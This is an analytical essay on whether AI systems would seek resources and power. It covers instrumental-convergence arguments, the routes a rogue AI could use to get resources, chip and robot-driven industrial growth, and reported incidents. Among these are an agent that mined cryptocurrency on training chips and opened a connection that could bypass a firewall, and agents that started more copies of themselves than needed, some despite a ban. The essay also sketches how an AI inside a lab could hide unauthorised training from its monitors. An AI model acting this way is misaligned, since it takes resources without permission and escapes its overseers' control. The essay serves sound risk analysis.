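Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up, and the three places are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. There are six possible orders, and shutdown is best in only two of them. If shutdown has the most points, swapping its points with those of a spot in the room gives a reward function that favours staying on. With 999 other places to stay, shutdown would be best in one in every thousand orders. Turner and colleagues give the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player,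 the game ends on one final screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes, so most ways of scoring the game make it better to stay alive.

The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in and acts optimally. The shutdown result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. "Most" means that every rearrangement of the points counts once, as if a developer were equally likely to produce any of them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and the acquisition argument depends on that claim.

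A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. Similar results hold for any decision-making method that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. This is closer to real AI, but it still doesn't predict which setting training will produce. In an online discussion, Jannes Elstner accepts that Turner's theorems are about a collection of possible agents, and suggests that later work by Victoria Krakovna comes closer to predicting what a particular trained agent will do.

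### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful for an AI to have to what it would pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and would probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

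Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires. In any single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, he finds three biases: towards acts with more predictable results, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that leave more choices for later. The second is also in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

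The third bias, towards keeping choices open, looks most like a desire for resources. Suppose the agent sees a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. It is equally likely to prefer any of the ten, so it takes the first only one time in ten. But Gallow shows that keeping choices open can mean taking great risks. If the safe option ends the game and surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, the agent is biased towards playing roulette.

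The best reply is that an AI with random desires is a poor model of the systems people build. Companies train AI to write software, answer customers and make money, and computing power helps with all of these. Considering only a one-off choice also leaves out later choices, which are the main reason to gather resources and almost the only reason to gather money.

Gallow is right, though, that the drawbacks of gathering resources matter. Some people reply that these would be very small for a superintelligence, and he objects that nobody can know what it would count as a drawback without knowing what it wants. That objection seems too strict, because delay and a high risk of failure are drawbacks for almost any goal that resources would serve, and both shrink as an agent becomes more able. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a reasonable middle position.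 He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may be of little use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they offer.

### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that showing AI threatens humanity's existence requires showing that many AI systems would want power strongly enough to disempower everyone permanently. As an analogy, he says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

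He does not think the theorems show this. They are mainly about avoiding shutdown, and he also objects to how they count states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. Dreamland contains more states to stay in than the rest of the world, so by the same reasoning most reward functions favour going there. If that is correct, the danger is easy to remove. But if a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as one, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

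The theorem is hard to read as a probability, because the share of reward functions that favour staying on depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and training does not pick reward functions at random. Thorstad compares the theorem with the claim that he is lucky not to be a robber, since most rearrangements of his values would make him one. His upbringing made those rearrangements unlikely, and he expects training to do the same for AI. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

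The acquisition argument can still hold despite much of this criticism, because it needs a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. An AI could take a few thousand chips because they would help with its task, without wanting control of the world. Developers also train many systems, and the argument might need only one with weak scruples. A model that gives the right answer in a conversation, as GPT-4o did when it refused, may still do something harmful when it is running programs and nobody has asked it a moral question. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

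Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care a little about people in other countries. This gives some reason to hope that a power-seeking AI would not cause human extinction, but much less reason to hope that it would leave people's resources alone, since states have often taken resources from one another.

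### Degrees of purpose and the sources of power

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a series of increasingly determined thermostats. The first has a goal only in a very weak sense, and the last buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Most useful systems could be somewhere in between. A robot might tidy a house through an enormous number of fixed reactions and never look for a new way to do it. Grace expects customers to avoid the most determined systems, because a system that pursues its goal by any means is likely to cause them trouble. She adds that short-term goals give little reason to accumulate resources, just as a player in a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time investing in better equipment.

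Grace wrote this in 2022, when the best-known systems turned a prompt into text or a picture. Companies now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours or days, so the market has moved further along her scale than she thought it might. The point about time still holds, because an agent that runs a business for a year has much more use for savings than one whose task ends in an afternoon.

Grace's other main argument is that intelligence alone brings people little power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean because of trade and other people's accumulated discoveries. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. Grace also cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more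 than average.

These comparisons are convincing for a single AI somewhat cleverer than a person, but weaker for a large population of copies, which might resemble the Manhattan Project more than von Neumann. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating, and says the total amount of AI labour matters. But an AI needs a large data centre to run hundreds of thousands of copies, so the point about copies supports the acquisition argument least at the start, when the AI has few resources.

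### Four ways to obtain resources

An AI might earn resources, persuade people to hand them over, steal them, or use what its owner has entrusted to it, and each method has its own obstacles.

AI systems cannot ordinarily own property, and Grace notes that the pay for their work goes to their owners. A rogue AI would need bank and cloud accounts in someone's name. Identity checks hindered the models in the RepliBench tests, though an AI that could pay a person to open the accounts might get around them.

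Competition may be the harder obstacle. Any honest business that runs the same model can offer the same work for little more than the cost of the chips. A rogue AI has that cost too, plus the cost of staying hidden. Once AI labour is common, a rogue AI could make a good profit only by doing things honest businesses refuse to do or by not paying for its chips.

An AI could try to gather resources by persuading people to hand them over. Grace describes a future in which AI systems own nothing and cannot vote, but speak so movingly that people are constantly tempted to give them power. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o suggest that some people would help an AI. Many small gifts could pay for a few servers. But to get thousands of good chips, an AI would have to turn to companies, where one persuaded employee would still have to get past colleagues, contracts and security staff.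 People also learn to resist new kinds of persuasion, as they have with advertising, and their own AI assistants could warn them.

An AI that stole money or computers would have to keep control of them. Fraud can bring in money quickly, but banks can freeze accounts and governments can order cloud companies to cut off a customer. Stolen computers are easiest to hide when they are small and scattered, but that also makes them nearly useless for training a large model. A large block of stolen chips would be far more useful, but the owner would soon notice that paying customers could no longer use it. A government that wanted the AI's help might protect the AI, but the AI would then depend on that government.

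Owners already give AI agents computers, passwords and budgets, so an agent that misuses them doesn't need to pass an identity check or break in. One per cent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 17,000 H100s, about 1.5 times what a criminal AI could rent with $200 million a year.

The main obstacles to an AI gathering resources are monitoring and the owner's ability to take everything back. Grace expects distrust to limit what people hand over, since nobody can yet verify what an AI values. She adds that employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules. But a company may accept the risk if its competitors are moving faster because they trust their AI with more.

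Rival AI systems make all four methods harder. They compete for the same customers, advise the targets of fraud and search networks for intruders.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (December 2025), a report by the team responsible for an AI agent, describes how a firewall at Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of suspicious activity from the servers training the agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins.

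The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning at irregular times over several training runs, so the engineers compared them with the agent's records. The alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The records showed that the agent itself had used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around the firewall. Neither action was mentioned in its instructions or required for its tasks.

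This is good evidence that an agent well short of superintelligence can take resources without permission. The agent used the easiest of the four methods, since it already had access to the chips. The account does not establish that the agent mined coins because they would help with something else, as the team suggests by calling the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning. Nothing in the account shows that the agent had a plan for the money, tried to keep it or used it to become more capable. The agent may have copied a pattern from the internet text it was trained on, since people who break into cloud servers often mine cryptocurrency on them.

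The episode is also mixed evidence on how easily such behaviour can be detected. An ordinary security system caught the mining, but the engineers did not at first suspect their own agent, and the behaviour happened repeatedly before they traced it. They then produced training examples in which agents had similar opportunities to misbehave but acted safely.

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raised further concerns about what AI agents might do without permission.

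### Agents that made too many copies

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models in a more controlled way. Each model ran as an online service on a group of servers and could start more copies of itself. In the first test, requests piled up and the agent had to bring response times back to an acceptable level. In the second, an automatic process kept removing copies to save resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. Nobody told the agents to copy themselves. The researchers ran each test ten times per model and counted how often an agent made more copies than it needed.

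| Model | Too many copies when the service was busy | Too many copies when the service was being cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

Over half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than they needed. In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies in ten trials, the two per trial that it needed, while Qwen2.5-72B made 66. Both completed the task every time, so a test of ability alone would not have shown this difference.

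The reason for the extra copies is less clear. The agents mostly used the standard command for adding capacity, and a cautious engineer who saw copies disappearing might also start a few spare ones. In the second test, the agents were told to keep the service running without interruption, so their behaviour fits an attempt to follow instructions as well as it fits a desire to survive. The table also doesn't show that threats always make agents more aggressive, since two of the five models made excess copies less often in the second test.

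A variation of the first test is more informative because the researchers told some agents not to use any of the cluster's resources, which made extra copies a clear violation. Under this rule, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped completely. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models obeyed perfectly, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still making 20 copies in ten trials. When the researchers added that a failed agent would be shut down, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They see this as a sign that pressure to survive can override a rule, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance.

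The two cases give some support to the acquisition argument's claim about motives. Today's agents sometimes take more than their tasks require, and sometimes ignore a direct ban. But neither case involved an agent that gathered resources over a long period, defended them or used them to improve itself.

### How much ability the process would need

Resource-gathering feeds on itself if each copy of an AI brings in enough to pay for more than one copy. Suppose the copies spend all their income on renting chips each month. Their number then changes by the factor

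monthly growth = (income per copy ÷ cost per copy) × share of copies that survive the month

On the assumptions used earlier for criminal AI agents, an H100 that costs $2 an hour can run about two copies of a leading model, so each copy costs around $730 a month. If each copy earns $800 a month after its other expenses and nobody shuts any down, the number of copies grows by about 10% a month. If banks, cloud companies and police remove a fifth of the copies each month, each copy must earn more than $910 a month to keep the number steady.

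Many people earn more than that from work they do entirely on a computer. An AI could pass the threshold without superintelligence, at least until competition drove the price of such work down towards $730. But it would have to operate dependably for months without help, finding customers or victims, keeping its accounts open, replacing lost servers and recovering from its own mistakes. Published tests have covered many of these steps separately, but none has shown a model doing all of them against real opposition.

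Becoming more capable in this way would be much slower than becoming more numerous. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years, or about 12.5% a month. A rogue population that grew by 10% a month would keep falling further behind OpenAI, even though it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would need more than four years to grow from 11,400 H100s to the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An AI that was much better at crime could grow faster, but it would also attract more attention. The AI could still do enormous harm in the meantime. This growth would lead to superintelligence only if the AI found a far more efficient way to improve or could keep downloading better models that other people had trained.

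An AI inside a leading company could skip these years of growth, since its developer already has the chips and may have asked it to design and run experiments. If it wanted a successor that shared its goals, it could hide the work among thousands of legitimate training runs. That would take skill at AI research and at deceiving its overseers, but perhaps not superintelligence.

Such an AI might also be harder to catch than the one at Alibaba. Mining cryptocurrency sends unusual traffic out through a firewall, but an unauthorised experiment on the company's own chips could look much like an authorised one. To tell them apart, the company would have to check what each experiment was for, and it may have given that job to another copy of the same AI.

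## Investment, chip-making and robots: how AI progress draws resources together

On November 19, 2026, investors paid about $81 billion for 980 million shares offered by Anthropic at $83 each. It was the largest share offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had set the previous record of about $75 billion five months earlier. No AI system had to deceive anyone or break into anything to bring in this money.

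The offering suggests a weaker form of the acquisition argument. As AI improves, people expect to profit from it, so they supply money, chips and electricity to the companies that build it. These companies then accumulate resources whether or not any AI system tries to acquire them.

### Money that people hand over

Most of the $81 billion probably went to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the sale, lists 97% of the planned shares as new and the rest as being sold by existing shareholders. At $2 per chip-hour, $81 billion would rent 4.6 million H100s for a year, if that many were available. It is also about 400 times the $200 million a year assumed earlier for a population of criminal AI agents, so a company with a popular product can evidently gather resources much faster than even a very successful thief.

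Much of the money will pay for computing power. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion from private investors, partly to expand its compute. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the share offering and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total. The offering would cover between a tenth and a seventh of the cost. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

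The largest technology companies are spending even more. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists five companies' planned capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent company), about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX. These figures add up to $828 billion, much of it for data centres and chips. Without SpaceX, the spending is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

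Investors can also stop funding this spending. All of these companies except Microsoft spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so some of them will need to borrow or raise more money. On October 30, worries about this spending helped cut the combined value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 by more than $1 trillion in a single day. Several banks nevertheless expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

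### What the spending supports

These figures are strong evidence that AI progress attracts resources long before anyone builds a superintelligent system. But they don't show which side is right, because they fit the concentration-first argument equally well. The companies are buying chips because they believe they cannot build better AI without them.

The spending gives almost no evidence about what a superintelligent system would do. People made all of these decisions, and they would presumably have paid as much for an AI with no goals if it sold equally well. Railway companies raised enormous sums in the 1840s for a technology that had no goals. It would be more relevant if a company's own models drafted its investment plans and regularly recommended more chips than independent analysts thought it needed.

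Investors also supply money without getting much control. A single Anthropic share, held by a company the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. A few people can therefore decide what runs in a data centre that thousands paid for.

Investment is concentrating resources in the AI industry, but so far it is also keeping several rival companies competitive. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) points out that Google planned to raise $80 billion of its own and that most large investors will spread their money across the leading AI companies.

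### Better chips from the same factories

It takes time to turn money into working computers. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. Davidson and colleagues describe two feedback loops through which AI might eventually speed up the supply of chips as well as the writing of software.

In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the circuits. The loop has four steps:

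1. AI designs a chip that performs more operations per second or uses less energy for each one.
2. Existing factories adopt the design and produce a large stock of the new chips.
3. AI companies use them to train and run more capable models.
4. Those models do more and better chip research.

Most of the delay is in manufacturing, because producing enough new chips to matter takes many months. Factories can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until the improved machines are built and installed.

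Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge to apprentices who don't work at AI companies, so those companies have little of it to train models on. Testing a new manufacturing process also requires physical experiments. Once AI can do the work, however, the returns to hardware research look good. Each doubling of spending on it has historically produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. AI that added only thinking would produce fewer, because the spending also paid for laboratories and equipment.

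The physical limit comes from the energy that computing uses. With present methods, chips might become about 200 times more efficient. Beyond that, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule of energy. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that one operation erases about ten bits:

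3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Today's best chips manage about 10¹³, so the limit is three million times higher. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that limit. The 200-fold figure is the safer guide because the larger one is based only on heat, not on whether anyone could build such a chip. Cannell's doubts about computers near the physical limits also apply here.

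### More chip factories

In the chip-production loop, AI increases the number of chips by using robots to mine and transport raw materials and to build and run factories. The extra chips run more AI, which designs better robots and directs the construction of more factories. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build, and robots would have to master a very wide range of physical work.

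Its limit also depends on energy. In early 2025, AI chips used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. Davidson and colleagues suppose that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow about 300,000 times as much computing, even if chips never improve. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would allow another billionfold increase. Companies have used up part of the 100-fold increase since early 2025, and covering much of the planet with solar panels would require a political decision as well as engineering.

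| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work AI takes over | Research at chip designers, chip manufacturers and equipment makers | Mining, construction and factory work |
| Longest delay | Many months | Years |
| Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | about 65% | about 80% |
| Countries most likely to take part | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | The same countries, China, the Gulf states and many others |

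The percentages leave out regulation and conflict, and Davidson and colleagues call them very rough. The slower loop has better odds because its returns hardly depend on new ideas. If twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, growth doesn't slow down, and any improvement in the robots makes it accelerate.

If AI ability keeps rising with computing power as it has so far, better chips would add about two more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and extra factories would add another two to five. Software has the most room to improve and could become 10¹² or 10¹³ times as efficient as it is today.

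### Robots that build robots

An industrial explosion is very fast economic growth that comes from robots building more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. Building more factories is of limited use today because there are too few workers to staff them. If factories could build robots to do that work, production could keep doubling.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast industry could grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He starts from the US government's 2017 tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, then adds the machinery each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. He assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour and that all output goes into new capacity, then calculates the fastest rate at which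 every industry could grow together.

A more technical account of the method, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year if factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency. The doubling time is then

ln 2 ÷ 0.788 = 0.88 years, or between ten and eleven months.

The price of robots has little effect on how quickly their number could double. A robot that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. But the number of robots could not double every six weeks, because each new one also needs its share of steelworks, factories and power stations, which take much longer to pay for themselves.

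Other assumptions change the doubling time more:

| Assumption | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| American methods of 2017, everything reinvested | about 1 year |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive, with factories keeping today's hours | just over 2 years |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

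The last estimate comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*. Small differences in doubling time soon lead to large differences in the number of robots. An economy that starts with 10,000 robots and doubles them every year has 320,000 after five years and about 10 million after ten. If the number doubles every 20 months instead, the economy has only 640,000 after ten years.

Some people expect growth to become even faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and each new fly has a brain, so some physical systems can copy themselves very quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, and nobody knows whether a machine could make general-purpose chips at that speed.

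Binder assumes no new technology, so his figures could be too low. He also assumes that AI can already do all human work, including every physical job, and his tables provide no evidence of when or whether it will be able to.

### The wait for power and chips

Binder's rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machinery and factories. Today's economy makes far more consumer goods and services, and hardly any autonomous robots. He estimates that after AGI arrived, the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years and the second only two. Within a few years, factories would go from making almost no robots to making tens of millions. At first, competition for machines and construction workers would raise the prices of physical goods.

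Power is probably the tightest constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with current technology, energy limits growth more than any other industry. Every industry uses energy, and power stations need a lot of steel, concrete and machinery relative to what they produce each year. Minerals are less of a problem, since mining makes up only about 1% of output. Mining copper, nickel and zinc might take two to three times as much equipment per tonne as deposits get worse, but this would barely lower the growth rate. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown a few times over, so the machines would have to run on something else.

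Construction time matters more as growth speeds up. If output doubles every ten months, materials that sit in an unfinished factory for two years could have contributed to more than two doublings elsewhere. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Robots working day and night might finish a factory in three to six months. The Shanghai example suggests that robot factories could be built quickly, but it is weak evidence about chip factories, which are much more complicated than car factories.

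Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* disputed whether chips would limit growth. One thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be very difficult with existing technology. The post's author replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an automated economy needs, so the economy can make up for long delays by starting more factories earlier. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build in an economy that doubles every year. Planners would have to start eight times as many factories as today's economy needs, because the economy will be eight times larger when they open.

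This works only if money can buy eight times as many of the right machines. ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced circuits, and they contain parts from many specialised suppliers. An economic table measured in dollars may not show that one supplier within a larger industry is irreplaceable, and the author accepted that the model might not capture such a bottleneck. Another commenter suggested that older chips would be much easier to produce in bulk. Many robots could probably use those, but frontier AI would still depend on the advanced ones.

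The delays are therefore a serious objection to a sudden industrial takeoff, but not to one spread over ten or twenty years. *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that the takeoff will start later and move more slowly than progress in AI. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to do the same.

### Who would have to agree

An AI can improve software inside one company, but a chip factory needs land, permits, water, electricity and equipment from several countries. Governments can see it being built years before it produces anything. ASML and TSMC can refuse to supply a customer, and their governments can forbid the sale. An AI would have great difficulty expanding chip production secretly, because it would need cooperation from many people who could ask what the factory was for.

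People may still cooperate readily while everyone expects to profit. Investors are backing suppliers as well as AI companies. The South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix, for example, raised $26.5 billion in its July share offering. An AI that helped its owners expand might gain far more computing power without anyone doing anything they considered dangerous.

Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but probably not prevent it. If one American state restricted robots, companies could build in a neighboring one, and if the whole country did, China could gain a much larger industrial base. This is a good reason to expect some country to go ahead, but a weaker reason to think a rogue AI could, since a government that allows factories for profit or military strength would still want to control them.

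Someone also has to want what the factories produce. One commenter on Binder's model asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that an arms race between states could absorb unlimited production, or that an AI in control of the factories would not need human customers. An arms race could plausibly drive growth under human control, but the second reply assumes that people have already lost control.

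### One winner or many

Davidson and colleagues expect the two hardware loops to spread power more widely than software progress would. Better chips would give influence to the owners of the chip supply chain. New factories would also give influence to miners, builders and energy producers. The stages that need the most resources would therefore involve the most owners.

That weakens one premise of the concentration-first argument. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software and chip design don't accelerate by themselves, and AI becomes far more capable than people only after a long industrial expansion. The takeoff would need enormous resources, but they could be spread across many companies and countries that trade with each other, much as Hanson expected in 2008. In another scenario, a software explosion comes first and quickly produces technology for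 building chips and factories faster. The company that led in software might then dominate industry too, if its suppliers could not demand a share of the gains.

Fast growth could also turn a short head start into a lasting advantage. If a country with a quarter of the world's industry doubled its output every year for two years while everyone else stood still, it would grow from 25 units to 100, compared with 75 for the rest of the world. If the others then started growing at the same rate, it would keep 57% of the total indefinitely. If its output doubled every 20 months instead, its share would reach only 43%. Rivals could prevent this lead by starting sooner or by copying the robots. A country that had to buy its chip-making machines from its rivals might also never get so far ahead.

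The leader in industry might not be the leader in AI. China and Saudi Arabia may be more willing and able to build quickly than the United States, and Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country built AGI first. It would start with more factories and fewer obstacles to building on a huge scale, but it would still need good AI to run the robots.

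Automation could concentrate power within each country even if the gains were spread evenly between countries. Binder argues that governments have had to consider their citizens' wishes partly because they needed those citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government with robot factories would need them less, as some governments with large oil revenues do now. Automation would also remove a protection against runaway AI, because fewer people could stop the machines by refusing to work. If people still had to do one task in every twenty, production could grow about 20-fold before it needed more workers, and during that time the existing workers could still shut much of it down.
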